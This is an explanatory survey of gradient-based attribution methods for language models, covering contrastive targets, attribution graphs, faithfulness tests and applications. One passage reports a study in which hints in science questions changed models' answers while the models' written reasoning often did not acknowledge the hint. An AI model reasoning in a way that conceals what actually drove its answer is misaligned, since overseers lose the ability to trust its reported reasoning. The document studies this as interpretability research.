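The language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". Their slides break the prediction of "barking" into several choices, including the part of speech, the "-ing" ending, something dogs do, and something unwelcome. "From" is a reasonable explanation because it calls for the "-ing" ending and so rules out most of the vocabulary, but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

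Yin and Neubig proposed a contrastive target, which is the model's output for the actual token minus its output for an alternative, called the foil. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so for gradient × input the contrastive score is one ordinary score minus another. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the paper:

| Token | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" − "crying" | "barking" − "walking" |
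|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| you | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| from | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"From" has the highest score for all three words, but nearly all of that score cancels out in the last two columns. "Dog" explains why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", and "stop" explains why it preferred "barking" to "walking".

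When the scores are gradient norms, one has to subtract the gradients first and then take the norm. If a token's gradients for "barking" and "crying" have equal lengths but point in different directions, subtracting the norms gives zero, although the token matters a great deal to the choice between the two words.

The difference between two logits also has a clear meaning, unlike a single logit, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

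Yin and Neubig tested the idea on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to find the deciding word in 12 types of sentence and checked how well each method's scores picked it out in GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. Contrastive scores did better overall, while ordinary scores didn't always beat random scores. In most cases the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction, as expected if ordinary scores favour the last token. The test assumes that the models rely on the same word a grammarian would point to.

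Explanations helped slightly when ten graduate students guessed which of two tokens GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. In the half of the examples where GPT-2 had preferred the wrong token, the contrastive scores raised accuracy only to 52.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

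### Log-probabilities and whole answers

The log-probability of a token is also a contrast, but with every token in the vocabulary. Its gradient is the gradient of the token's logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model gives "barking" a probability of 0.5, "crying" 0.3, "walking" 0.2 and everything else zero. With the scores in the table, "dog" gets 1.2 − 0.88 = 0.32, "stop" gets 0.19 and "from" gets 0.05. The alternatives here are all "-ing" words, so "from" again no longer has the highest score. If "barking" had a probability close to 1, the contrast would be mostly with "barking" itself, and every score would be close to zero.

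Log-probabilities are useful for longer outputs because they add up:

log P(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …

where each term depends on the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. Once the answer exists, a transformer can compute all of these terms in one forward pass, and one backward pass from the total gives a gradient for every prompt token. For gradient × input, this produces the same scores as building the table with log-probability targets and adding up its rows. It takes far less computation, but the separate rows are lost.

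The total log-probability counts every answer token equally. In "The answer is 10", most of the tokens are phrasing, so someone who wants to know where the number came from should make "10" the only target. One can also contrast two whole answers by subtracting one total from the other. Each additional token lowers an answer's total, so if the answers differ in length, the contrast partly reflects that.

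Sarti and colleagues' software library, Inseq, can also score a text that the user supplies instead of one the model generated. Users can then ask what in the prompt would have supported a different answer. Sarti and colleagues warn that this has limits when the supplied text is very unlike what the model would write.

### Influence through intermediate text

Suppose a prompt reads "Anna has three boxes of four pens. She gives away two. How many are left?" and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10." The words "three" and "four" affected the final "10" mainly by leading the model to write "12". Picking a token is a discrete step with no useful derivative, so a gradient for "10" treats the "12" as a fixed input, and the first sentence of the prompt may get almost no credit.

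*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method meant to restore this credit. CAGE starts from the full table of scores that any ordinary attribution method produces, including the columns for generated text. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, so every row adds up to 1. Each number is then the weight of a link from an earlier piece of text to a later one. To find how much a prompt sentence influenced the answer, CAGE multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the products.

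For the pens, the table could look like this:

| | "three boxes of four" | "gives away two" | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The direct scores for the last line are 0.1 for the first prompt sentence and 0.3 for the second. The path through "3 × 4 = 12" adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the first sentence and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the second. The totals, which add up to 1, are 0.64 and 0.36, so the first sentence now ranks higher.

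If A is the square matrix of all the weights, with zeros in the rows for the prompt, the totals for every piece of text are

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths of two links, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. The series ends because links only run forward in the text. (The paper also gives a formula for a single row. Taken literally, it covers only paths with one intermediate stop, so the matrix version is safer to implement.) To explain several pieces of output, CAGE adds up their rows of Y.

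Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a description of the model's internal computation. A prompt sentence that made the answer less likely gets zero direct credit. Dividing by the row total also hides how large the scores were. A row with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 becomes 0.67 and 0.33, as if those inputs fully determined the text. Without the division, however, products of large scores can grow until one irrelevant sentence outweighs the rest. In trials on 100 inputs, the division clearly helped when the original scores came from removing sentences, but made almost no difference when they came from IG multiplied by attention weights.

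The main experiments compared CAGE with adding up direct scores, using two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The original scores came from five methods: IG, IG multiplied by attention, and three that remove or replace text. The three datasets were MorehopQA, whose questions take several steps to answer; Facts, where the model must list some of the claims in the prompt; and Math, whose word problems contain irrelevant sentences. Walker and Ewetz deleted prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked how fast the probability of the output fell.

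CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on MorehopQA and Facts with the two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average, and in all 40 comparisons on Math with all four models, by 16% on average. Some margins are tiny (0.184 against 0.185 in one case), and for IG alone the average gains are about 7% and 8%.

The average gains of up to 40% cited in the paper's abstract come from a different measure, which is how evenly the scores covered the relevant sentences in Math. CAGE won 17 of those 20 comparisons, and all three losses involved IG, alone or with attention. Counting indirect influence seems to help, but the evidence is weaker for gradient methods than for methods that remove text.

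### Combining gradients with attention

CAGE depends on the quality of the scores in each row. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, a new way to compute a row for decoder-only models, which process the prompt and their own output as one sequence.

The target is the logit of the next token. In a given layer, Grad-ELLM takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention output at the current position, which gives a weight for each entry of that vector. The score for position i is

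Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × (w · vᵢ))

where w is the gradient, vᵢ the value vector and λᵢ a weight for how strongly the current position draws on position i. Grad-ELLM adds up these scores over a chosen number of layers and rescales the result.

If λᵢ were the real attention weights, this would be gradient × activation with the attention held fixed and the negative scores removed. Huang and Chan instead rescale the matching scores between query and keys so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose three positions have matching scores of 5, 3 and 1, and w · v is 2, 4 and 3. The real attention weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which give scores of about 1.7, 0.5 and 0.05. The rescaled weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, which give 2, 2 and 0. Huang and Chan rescale because softmax weights concentrate on a few tokens and can hide others with similar information. But the resulting scores no longer estimate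 what each position contributed to the actual output.

A token's score can also reflect information from other tokens, because beyond the first layer, the vector at its position contains information that earlier attention blocks moved there. If the model has already copied information about "dog" to the position of "from", Grad-ELLM credits "from".

On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets on a measure that removes high-scoring tokens, but it fell behind gradient × input on a measure that keeps them. Without BoolQ, plain attention weights would have had a higher average than Grad-ELLM on the first measure for Llama. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each model and dataset using the same measures they report, which favours their method.

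### Words, sentences and documents

A table with a row and a column for every token is hard to use, so most studies of long texts combine the scores. According to Sarti and colleagues, researchers usually merge the scores for the pieces of a split word, such as "Expl" and "anation", then reduce each vector to a single number. For tasks such as summarisation, they then combine the word scores into sentence scores. Scores for whole documents in a prompt can be calculated the same way.

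Summing and averaging token scores can rank sentences in opposite orders. Suppose one sentence has 20 tokens, one with a score of 2 and the rest with 0, while another has four tokens with scores of 0.2 each. The sums are 2 and 0.8, but the averages are 0.1 and 0.2. Summing keeps the total that methods such as IG are designed to preserve, but it gives longer sentences higher scores when most token scores are positive. Averaging can give a long sentence a low score even if it contains a decisive word, such as "not". Walker and Ewetz average the scores over every pair of tokens in two sentences, so the choice between summing and averaging also affects the sentence weights in their graph.

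Ablation can compete with gradient methods when whole sentences are scored instead of tokens. Removing each sentence of a 12-sentence prompt in turn takes 12 extra forward runs, fewer than IG needs with 20 steps. On MorehopQA with Llama 3 8B, sentence removal without the graph scored 0.341 on Walker and Ewetz's deletion measure, where lower is better, and IG with the graph scored 0.412. The measure also works by removing sentences, so it probably favours methods that do the same.

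### Cost and software

Huang and Chan timed several methods on film reviews, with the model giving a one-word answer for each. With Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per review, gradient × input took 0.63 seconds, and IG with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time inside the model, took 45.2 seconds. Grad-ELLM and gradient × input both need one forward and one backward pass, so the gap between them may be partly due to the software. If every token of a 200-token answer took as long, a full table of scores would take about two minutes with gradient × input and over 20 minutes with IG.

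Each pass is slower and uses more memory when the prompt is long. A 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt produces a table of about 5.1 million scores. Filling it with gradient × input takes 500 backward passes, while attributing the log-probability of the whole answer takes one. CAGE needs the rows for the intermediate text, so a single pass isn't enough.

For long inputs, Bau Lab suggests combining scores by sentence, scoring only the output tokens of interest, or using sliding windows. Scoring fewer output tokens reduces the number of passes, while combining gradient scores afterwards only makes the table easier to read. Windows save memory but change the prediction, because the model no longer receives the text outside the window.

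Most users rely on existing libraries for this scoring. Captum is a general attribution library for PyTorch models, and Inseq takes most of its methods from Captum and applies them at each step of text generation. Inseq can limit the scoring to a chosen span of the output, combine scores across tokens and words, and load large models at reduced numerical precision to save memory. In a small manual check, Sarti and colleagues found that the lower precision hardly changed the scores.

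Inseq also has a built-in contrastive target, but it subtracts probabilities rather than logits. Suppose "from" rules out other words, raising the probability of "barking" from 0.25 to 0.5 and that of "crying" from 0.025 to 0.05. Their ratio stays at 10, so the logit difference doesn't change and "from" gets no credit. The probability difference doubles from 0.225 to 0.45, so "from" can return to the top of the list.

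## What have attributions shown about how language models behave?

Attribution scores for one prompt can suggest why a model gave one answer, but a claim about its general behaviour needs scores from many prompts. The claim is much stronger if changing the input also affects the output as the scores imply. Studies of worked examples in prompts come close to this standard because researchers can write prompts knowing which part should matter.

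### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning is when a model works out how to answer a new question from several solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 ICLR workshop poster by Datta, Wang and colleagues, applied IG to such prompts and found that later examples generally received higher scores. Methods that don't use gradients had already shown the same bias. Datta and colleagues conclude that IG reliably captures the influence of individual examples, but a method that scored late tokens higher regardless of their influence would also produce this pattern.

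In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts for which they knew which example determined the answer. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". A single example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to complete "i", which becomes "iii" if it adds two letters and "ii" if it doubles them. Four more tasks had the same structure, and a sixth only required the model to look up a value listed in the prompt.

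Ye and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters until they could solve the tasks, wrote 360 questions per task, and discarded any that a model got wrong. They summed the token scores within each example and counted how often the deciding example ranked first or in the top two. Each prompt had ten examples, so random scores would rank the deciding example first 10% of the time.

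The gradient norm, the simplest method, usually did best among the gradient methods, and IG did worst on all six tasks. No method worked well on three of the tasks, which involved grammar, word categories or capitalisation. Ye and colleagues suspect that IG did badly because a prompt halfway along the path from the baseline no longer poses the same task. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of target, because the gradient norm and gradient × input had a contrastive target, with the other rule's answer as the foil, while IG explained the probability of the correct answer alone.

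On the look-up task with the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, IG found the deciding example more often when that example came near the end of the prompt. Only that example contains the answer, so the model needs it wherever it appears. This suggests that at least some of IG's bias towards later examples comes from IG itself, although the evidence comes from one task on one small model.

Gradient methods also tended to do worse as models got larger, whereas asking the model which example had mattered worked better. As prompts grew to 50 or 100 examples, asking the model worked worse, while the gradient methods held steady or improved.

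Ye and colleagues learned most about the models' behaviour from a different method. They blocked attention to one example at a time and measured the drop in the answer's probability. This should always pick out the deciding example, since the prompt is ambiguous without it, yet it often failed. To find out why, they gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with no deciding example at all:

| Two possible rules | Still correct when the first rule applies | Still correct when the second rule applies | Blocking ranks the deciding example first |
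|---|---|---|---|
| Letter's position, or odd letter out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb form, or article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective, or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In the first row, the model assumes the position rule unless something contradicts it. When the position rule is correct, the deciding example changes nothing, and no ablation can reveal its importance. (This isn't the whole explanation. The second and fourth rows have similar splits but very different results for blocking.)

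The default rules also make it harder to judge gradient methods. If Gemma-2-2B would have followed the position rule anyway, a method that gives the deciding example a low score may be describing the model correctly, even though the test counts this as an error. Changing the input revealed these defaults, which gradient scores alone would not have done.

### Written reasoning

A "chain of thought" is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to see how these steps affect a model's use of the question in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*. They ran the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on 50 questions from each of four datasets, which covered film-review sentiment, coin flips, school mathematics and common sense. They marked the relevant tokens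 by hand, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem, and computed the tokens' attribution scores for the final answer token. They used gradient × input and the gradient norm, each with an ordinary and a contrastive target.

Wu and colleagues found that the relevant tokens scored lower with a chain of thought, on all four datasets and with all four methods. They had expected higher scores, and suggest that the scores were spread over a longer text. Another likely reason is that the gradient treats the written steps as fixed, so the scores leave out the question's influence on those steps.

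The scores also varied less when Wu and colleagues reworded the questions or generated 20 different outputs for the same question. They take this to mean that the model uses the question more stably. But smaller scores have less room to vary. If a score drops from 10 to 1, a 20% variation drops from 2 to 0.2, even though the relative variation is the same. The study also can't explain why chains of thought help larger models, because GPT-J's accuracy improved only on the film reviews, from 50% to 64%.

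In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) try to measure whether an answer comes from the written reasoning or bypasses it. They take the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to each token's embedding, compute its length, and add up the lengths separately for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. If the totals are 2, 6 and 2, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the reasoning's share is 0.6. A large share for the prompt is supposed to indicate a shortcut.

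To test this, they added hints to difficult science questions and kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. They therefore already knew that the hint mattered, and could test whether the model acknowledged it in its reasoning. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient shares were consistent with these judgments. Qwen3-8B had a smaller share on the prompt and a larger one on the reasoning, and both differences were statistically significant. A measure based on blocking the answer's attention to the reasoning ranked the two models in the wrong order.

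But with only two models, each measure had an even chance of ranking them correctly. The significance tests show that the models differ, but the difference could have causes unrelated to honesty. For example, the shares are sums over tokens, so a model that writes longer reasoning will tend to have a larger reasoning share. The gradient at a prompt token also includes paths where attention carries information from the prompt to the reasoning positions and then to the answer, so a large prompt share doesn't necessarily mean that the answer bypassed the reasoning. A better test would compare cases where the same model admits using the hint with cases where it hides it.

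Scores can also compare steps within the reasoning. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses IG to score segments by how much they raise or lower the probability of the correct answer. It warns against discarding segments with negative scores, since they may be mistakes that the model needed to make to find the solution. This is plausible because a sentence that proposes a wrong answer may lead the model to check its work, even though it makes the right answer less likely when the rest of the text is held fixed.

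*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of measuring a sentence's influence and found that the most influential sentences typically plan or backtrack. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates, without gradients, how each step affects the log-probability of later steps. The number of forward passes this takes grows only in proportion to the number of steps. On four reasoning models and five datasets, its scores were more faithful than those of the alternatives tested, and the structure of the reasoning differed between models and subjects.

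### Supplied text or memory

Many products retrieve documents and add them to the prompt for the model to use in its answers. Users want to know which passage an answer came from, and whether it came from the documents at all.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) presents MIRAGE, which extends PECoRe, an earlier method by Sarti and colleagues. MIRAGE first compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved documents to find the answer tokens that depend on them. It uses gradients, or another attribution method, only to trace the change in those predictions to particular tokens in the documents. Suppose the answer is "The meeting is in Lisbon", and the documents raise the probability of "Lisbon" from 0.02 to 0.9 but hardly affect "The meeting is in". MIRAGE then needs to trace only "Lisbon", and the highest scores should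 fall on the passage that names the city.

The method is less informative when the model can already answer from memory. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that if a document overlaps with the training data, a model can rely entirely on memory and still produce text that agrees with the document. This output looks the same as output based on the document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods fail in this situation and calls for methods that can distinguish the two sources.

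The arithmetic of IG shows one reason for the difficulty. If the baseline blanks out the documents and the target is the answer's log-probability, the document scores add up to the difference in log-probability with and without the documents. For "Lisbon", that is log(0.9 / 0.02), or 3.8. If the question is about the capital of France and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 without the documents and 0.99 with them, the scores add up to only 0.1. The scores correctly measure how much the documents changed the prediction, but they don't show whether the model copied "Paris" from the documents or recalled it, because they cover input tokens and the memory is in the weights. Relevance propagation has the opposite problem. It doesn't subtract a second run, so it distributes the whole logit over the tokens, including any part the model would have produced from memory.

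Studies that read the activations directly have made more progress on this question. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a probe can predict whether context or memory is driving an answer, and that the signal is clearest in the upper-middle layers. The model was substantially more likely to make an error when it used the wrong source, especially when misleading context overrode what it had learned in training, but it still made many errors when it used the right one. Yu and colleagues looked for traces of memorisation in the activations of nine models and found patterns that generalised across tasks, but their method can't prove which source produced any particular answer.

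### A heatmap of one patient

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify 768 patients as having a HIGH or LOW risk of diabetes. Some prompts stated how serious missing a patient was relative to raising a false alarm. A sensible decision-maker should choose HIGH more readily as missed cases become more serious, and LOW more readily as false alarms do.

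Liu and colleagues computed the token scores in Llama-3.1-70B by multiplying each position's residual stream vector by its gradient at three layers. The target was the log-odds of HIGH against LOW, combining capitalisation variants such as "High" and "high". In the first layer, high-scoring tokens included "diabetes", "glucose", "148" (the patient's glucose level) and "Hg", which is part of a blood-pressure unit and contains no information about the patient. By the middle layer, the scores had shifted to other tokens, and in the last layer almost no attribution remained. When the prompt stated that the two errors were equally costly, "148" and "diabetes" moved from supporting HIGH towards supporting LOW.

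The maps show one patient under two prompts. The appendix calls them illustrative, not a statistical test, although the discussion refers to attributions "across all the patients". The last layer is empty, as it would be for any model of this design. After the final layer, only the vector at the last position affects the next token, so every other position has a gradient of exactly zero. The final normalisation makes the last position's own score close to zero.

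The evidence about behaviour comes from changing the prompt for all 768 patients. The statement that the errors were equally costly moved all four models towards LOW. For the median patient, it lowered Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of HIGH by 1.125, cutting the odds by about two thirds. The shifts in the heatmap agree with this result, but the experiment on all 768 patients had already measured the effect.

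The heatmap also doesn't bear on the study's main finding, which concerns unequal costs. Liu and colleagues tested each model with three wordings of the cost statement, raising each cost in turn from 2 to 20 times the other. Decisions shifted in the right direction for both costs in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Those two were larger models (Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B) with the original wording, and both failed when the wording changed. Probes could recover which cost was higher from every model's activations, so the information was present even where the decisions didn't follow it.

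### Fingerprints of models

Attribution scores can also be used to compare models. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) computed gradient × input scores for 239 open-weight models on the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It scored every token in the question once for each possible answer, using the answer's total log-probability as the target. Because models split text into tokens differently, ABLE spread each token's score evenly over its characters, then added up the character scores in each word. This produced roughly 100,000 numbers per model, which a random projection compressed while approximately preserving the distances between models.

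These fingerprints tend to group models by family. Some fine-tuned models sit closer to others with the same speciality, so that two mathematics models from different families appear near each other. To test whether the fingerprints could reveal that two models are related, for example because one is a fine-tuned version of the other, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of models. A third of the 135 pairs had a documented relationship. The main rivals used the models' outputs or the embeddings they produce for documents:

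| Basis of comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores (ABLE) | 86.7% | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| Geometry of document embeddings | 81.5% | 66.2% | 95.6% |
| Log-likelihoods of fixed texts | 72.1% | 58.6% | 86.1% |
| Similarity of outputs (PhyloLM) | 70.4% | 59.6% | 84.4% |

Precision is the share of predicted relationships that were documented, and recall is the share of documented relationships that the classifier found. ABLE's lead in accuracy is small. Each test set had only 27 pairs, and ABLE got about 1.4 more right than the next-best method. Always answering "unrelated" would have been right 67% of the time. On AUC, which measures how well a method ranks related pairs above unrelated ones, ABLE scored 0.906 and the embedding method 0.911. The two methods seem about equally informative, with ABLE's classifier more cautious about predicting a relationship.

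Wang and colleagues also used the fingerprints to choose which model should answer a given question. This gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a system that learned its model representations specifically for the task and 60.5% for always using the single best model. The fingerprints also make it easier to add a new model, because the representations of the others don't need retraining.

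In a third test, a linear model predicted each model's scores on five benchmarks from its fingerprint. The correlations between predicted and reported scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, and they hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed questions from the benchmark they were predicting. But they report no competing method for this test, and the collection contains many closely related models, so the linear model could do well by giving a fine-tuned model roughly the same score as the models related to it.

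Unlike a single heatmap, ABLE aggregates over many prompts and models, and it shows that gradient × input scores contain consistent information about the model that produced them. Wang and colleagues caution that similar fingerprints don't prove that one model derives from another, since similar training data or tasks could have the same effect. Fingerprints also don't have to explain a model's behaviour correctly to be distinctive, because ABLE could still tell families of models apart if gradient × input credited the wrong words in every question, but did so consistently for each family.

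## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a trained language model. Training adjusts billions of weights without recording which words should matter to which prediction. A person's view of which words matter can't settle the question, because the model may have used others. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

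Researchers call an attribution faithful if it matches what drives the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this testable by defining faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance, so a score can be faithful for one kind of change and not for another. The scores must predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must be valid. Masking a token, for example, is valid only if the model saw masked text during training. Gradients fail the first requirement because sensitivity to a tiny change doesn't predict the effect of removing a word. Ablation methods fail the second because the altered text is unlike the training data.

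### Deleting and keeping tokens

The most common test removes the parts of the prompt with the highest scores and checks whether the output changes. Walker and Ewetz apply it to generated answers as follows:

1. Compute the probability of the original answer given the full prompt.
2. Replace the highest-scoring sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and compute the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking without restoring any sentences.
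4. Plot the probability against the share of the prompt removed, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose a prompt has four sentences and the answer's probability, as a share of its original value, falls from 1 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area is about 0.28. A worse ranking might give 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, with an area of about 0.63. A smaller area is better because it means the highest-scoring sentences were the ones supporting the answer.

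This version is called RISE, after the image-explanation method that introduced it. RISE uses only the order of the attribution scores, so scores of 100, 2 and 1 get the same result as 3, 2 and 1. MAS (Magnitude Aligned Scoring) also measures whether the sizes of the scores match the sizes of the drops. The two metrics can rank methods differently. With Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA, removing sentences one at a time did better than ReAGent, which replaces text with another model's suggestions, on RISE (0.341 against 0.358, where lower is better) but worse on MAS (0.526 against 0.505). IG came last on both.

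One can also run the test in reverse, by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens or adding them back one by one, and check how quickly the original output returns. Deleting and keeping measure different things when a text is redundant. If a review calls a film "dull and tedious", removing either word may leave the classification unchanged, while either word alone may be enough to make it negative.

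Huang and Chan ran deletion and insertion tests on Llama-3.1-8B with three classification datasets, removing or adding 5% of the tokens at a time and measuring how often the answer flipped. On deletion, where higher is better, IG scored 0.245 and random attribution scored 0.231. On insertion, where lower is better, IG scored 0.153 and random attribution scored 0.213. The deletion result alone would make IG look almost useless.

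### Damaged text and unequal deletions

A prompt with half its words replaced by end-of-sequence tokens looks unlike anything in the training data, so training did little to determine how the model should respond to it. Some of the drop in the answer's probability may come from this unfamiliarity rather than from the loss of information. A method could even do well by giving high scores to punctuation and line breaks, if removing them stopped the model from answering in the expected format. Huang and Chan had to add the marker that opens the model's turn to every Llama prompt because the model might otherwise have answered in the wrong form.

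An earlier test by Zhao and Shan tried to reduce the damage by making the deletions random. It treats each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token's embedding, and sets the other embeddings to zero. If the output stays close to the original, the method does well. But a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, Huang and Chan found:

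| Scores | Expected number of words kept | Result (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers beat every established method because they kept four times as many words as the gradient scores did.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each list of scores so that the average equals a target π:

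(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.315. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The order hasn't changed, but the test now keeps half the tokens on average, as it will for any other method with π set to 0.5.

The test then measures how far the next-token probabilities move. Let D be the distance between the probabilities for the original and the altered prompt, and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. Two measures follow:

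π-Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀, when high-scoring tokens are more likely to stay

π-Soft-NC = D / D₀, when high-scoring tokens are more likely to go

Higher is better for both. Huang and Chan repeat the test for π from 0.05 to 0.95, averaging 15 random draws at each value, and report the area under the resulting curve.

Grad-ELLM's lead on the removal measure for the two smaller models also held for Llama-3.1-70B, and no method was consistently best on the keeping measure. The averages for the 70B model show how little this ranking settles:

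| Scores | Removal (π-Soft-NC) | Keeping (π-Soft-NS) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.420 | 0.593 |
| Attention weights | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Plain gradient | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| Random | 0.377 | 0.510 |
| Gradient × input | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.370 | 0.590 |
| IG | 0.366 | 0.601 |

On the removal measure, random scores beat three of the standard methods, and at least two methods on each of the smaller models. Every method beat random scores on the keeping measure, but Huang and Chan report that the advantage generally appears only when the test keeps more than half the text. They can't tell whether this is because the task needs the context or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

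The result also depends on whether the model recomputes its attention weights after the deletion, as it does in the main experiments. When Huang and Chan held the weights at their original values, Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh of nine on the removal measure for one of the smaller models, though it stayed first for the other. The protocol corrects the unequal deletions, but it still sets embeddings to zero, so the altered inputs remain unlike real text.

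### Comparison with leave-one-out

A gentler test is leave-one-out ablation, which removes one token at a time from the full prompt. A method passes if its scores correlate with the resulting drops in the target. You and colleagues ran the comparison on BERT classifiers for short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDb):

| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDb |
|---|---|---|
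| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 |

(Attention Rollout multiplies attention weights across layers.)

You et al. blame AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST on its softmax rule and its equal split of products, neither of which CP-LRP uses. To find where the problem arises, they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's, first in one layer at a time and then in growing blocks from either end of the network. The correlation improved most when they changed the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12 on SST.

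The BERT experiment can't show which rule is at fault, because each switch removes both rules from the weights' side of attention at once. Better evidence against equal splitting comes from the small image classifier with no softmax, where AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 or −0.07, depending on the order of multiplication. IG's correlation was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with ablation.

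Leave-one-out is an imperfect reference. It double-counts products, as gradient × input does, and in the "dull and tedious" review it could give both words scores close to zero. It also isn't the best method on tests that delete many tokens. You et al. compared the model's output when the least relevant tokens were removed first with its output when the most relevant were removed first, where a larger gap is better. On IMDb, the gap was 3.14 when they ranked tokens by leave-one-out, 6.36 with AttnLRP and 6.75 with CP-LRP. A method can therefore predict the effect of removing many words better than leave-one-out does, even if its scores correlate weakly with the effect of removing one.

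### Cases where grammar supplies the answer

Grammar offers a way to test attributions without damaging the text. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to be plural because of "keys". Arras and colleagues built a dataset of 29,000 such cases from real sentences, using a parser to identify the subject of each verb. They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and kept only the cases where the model preferred the correct one. This table gives the share of cases in which the subject had one of the two highest scores:

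| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
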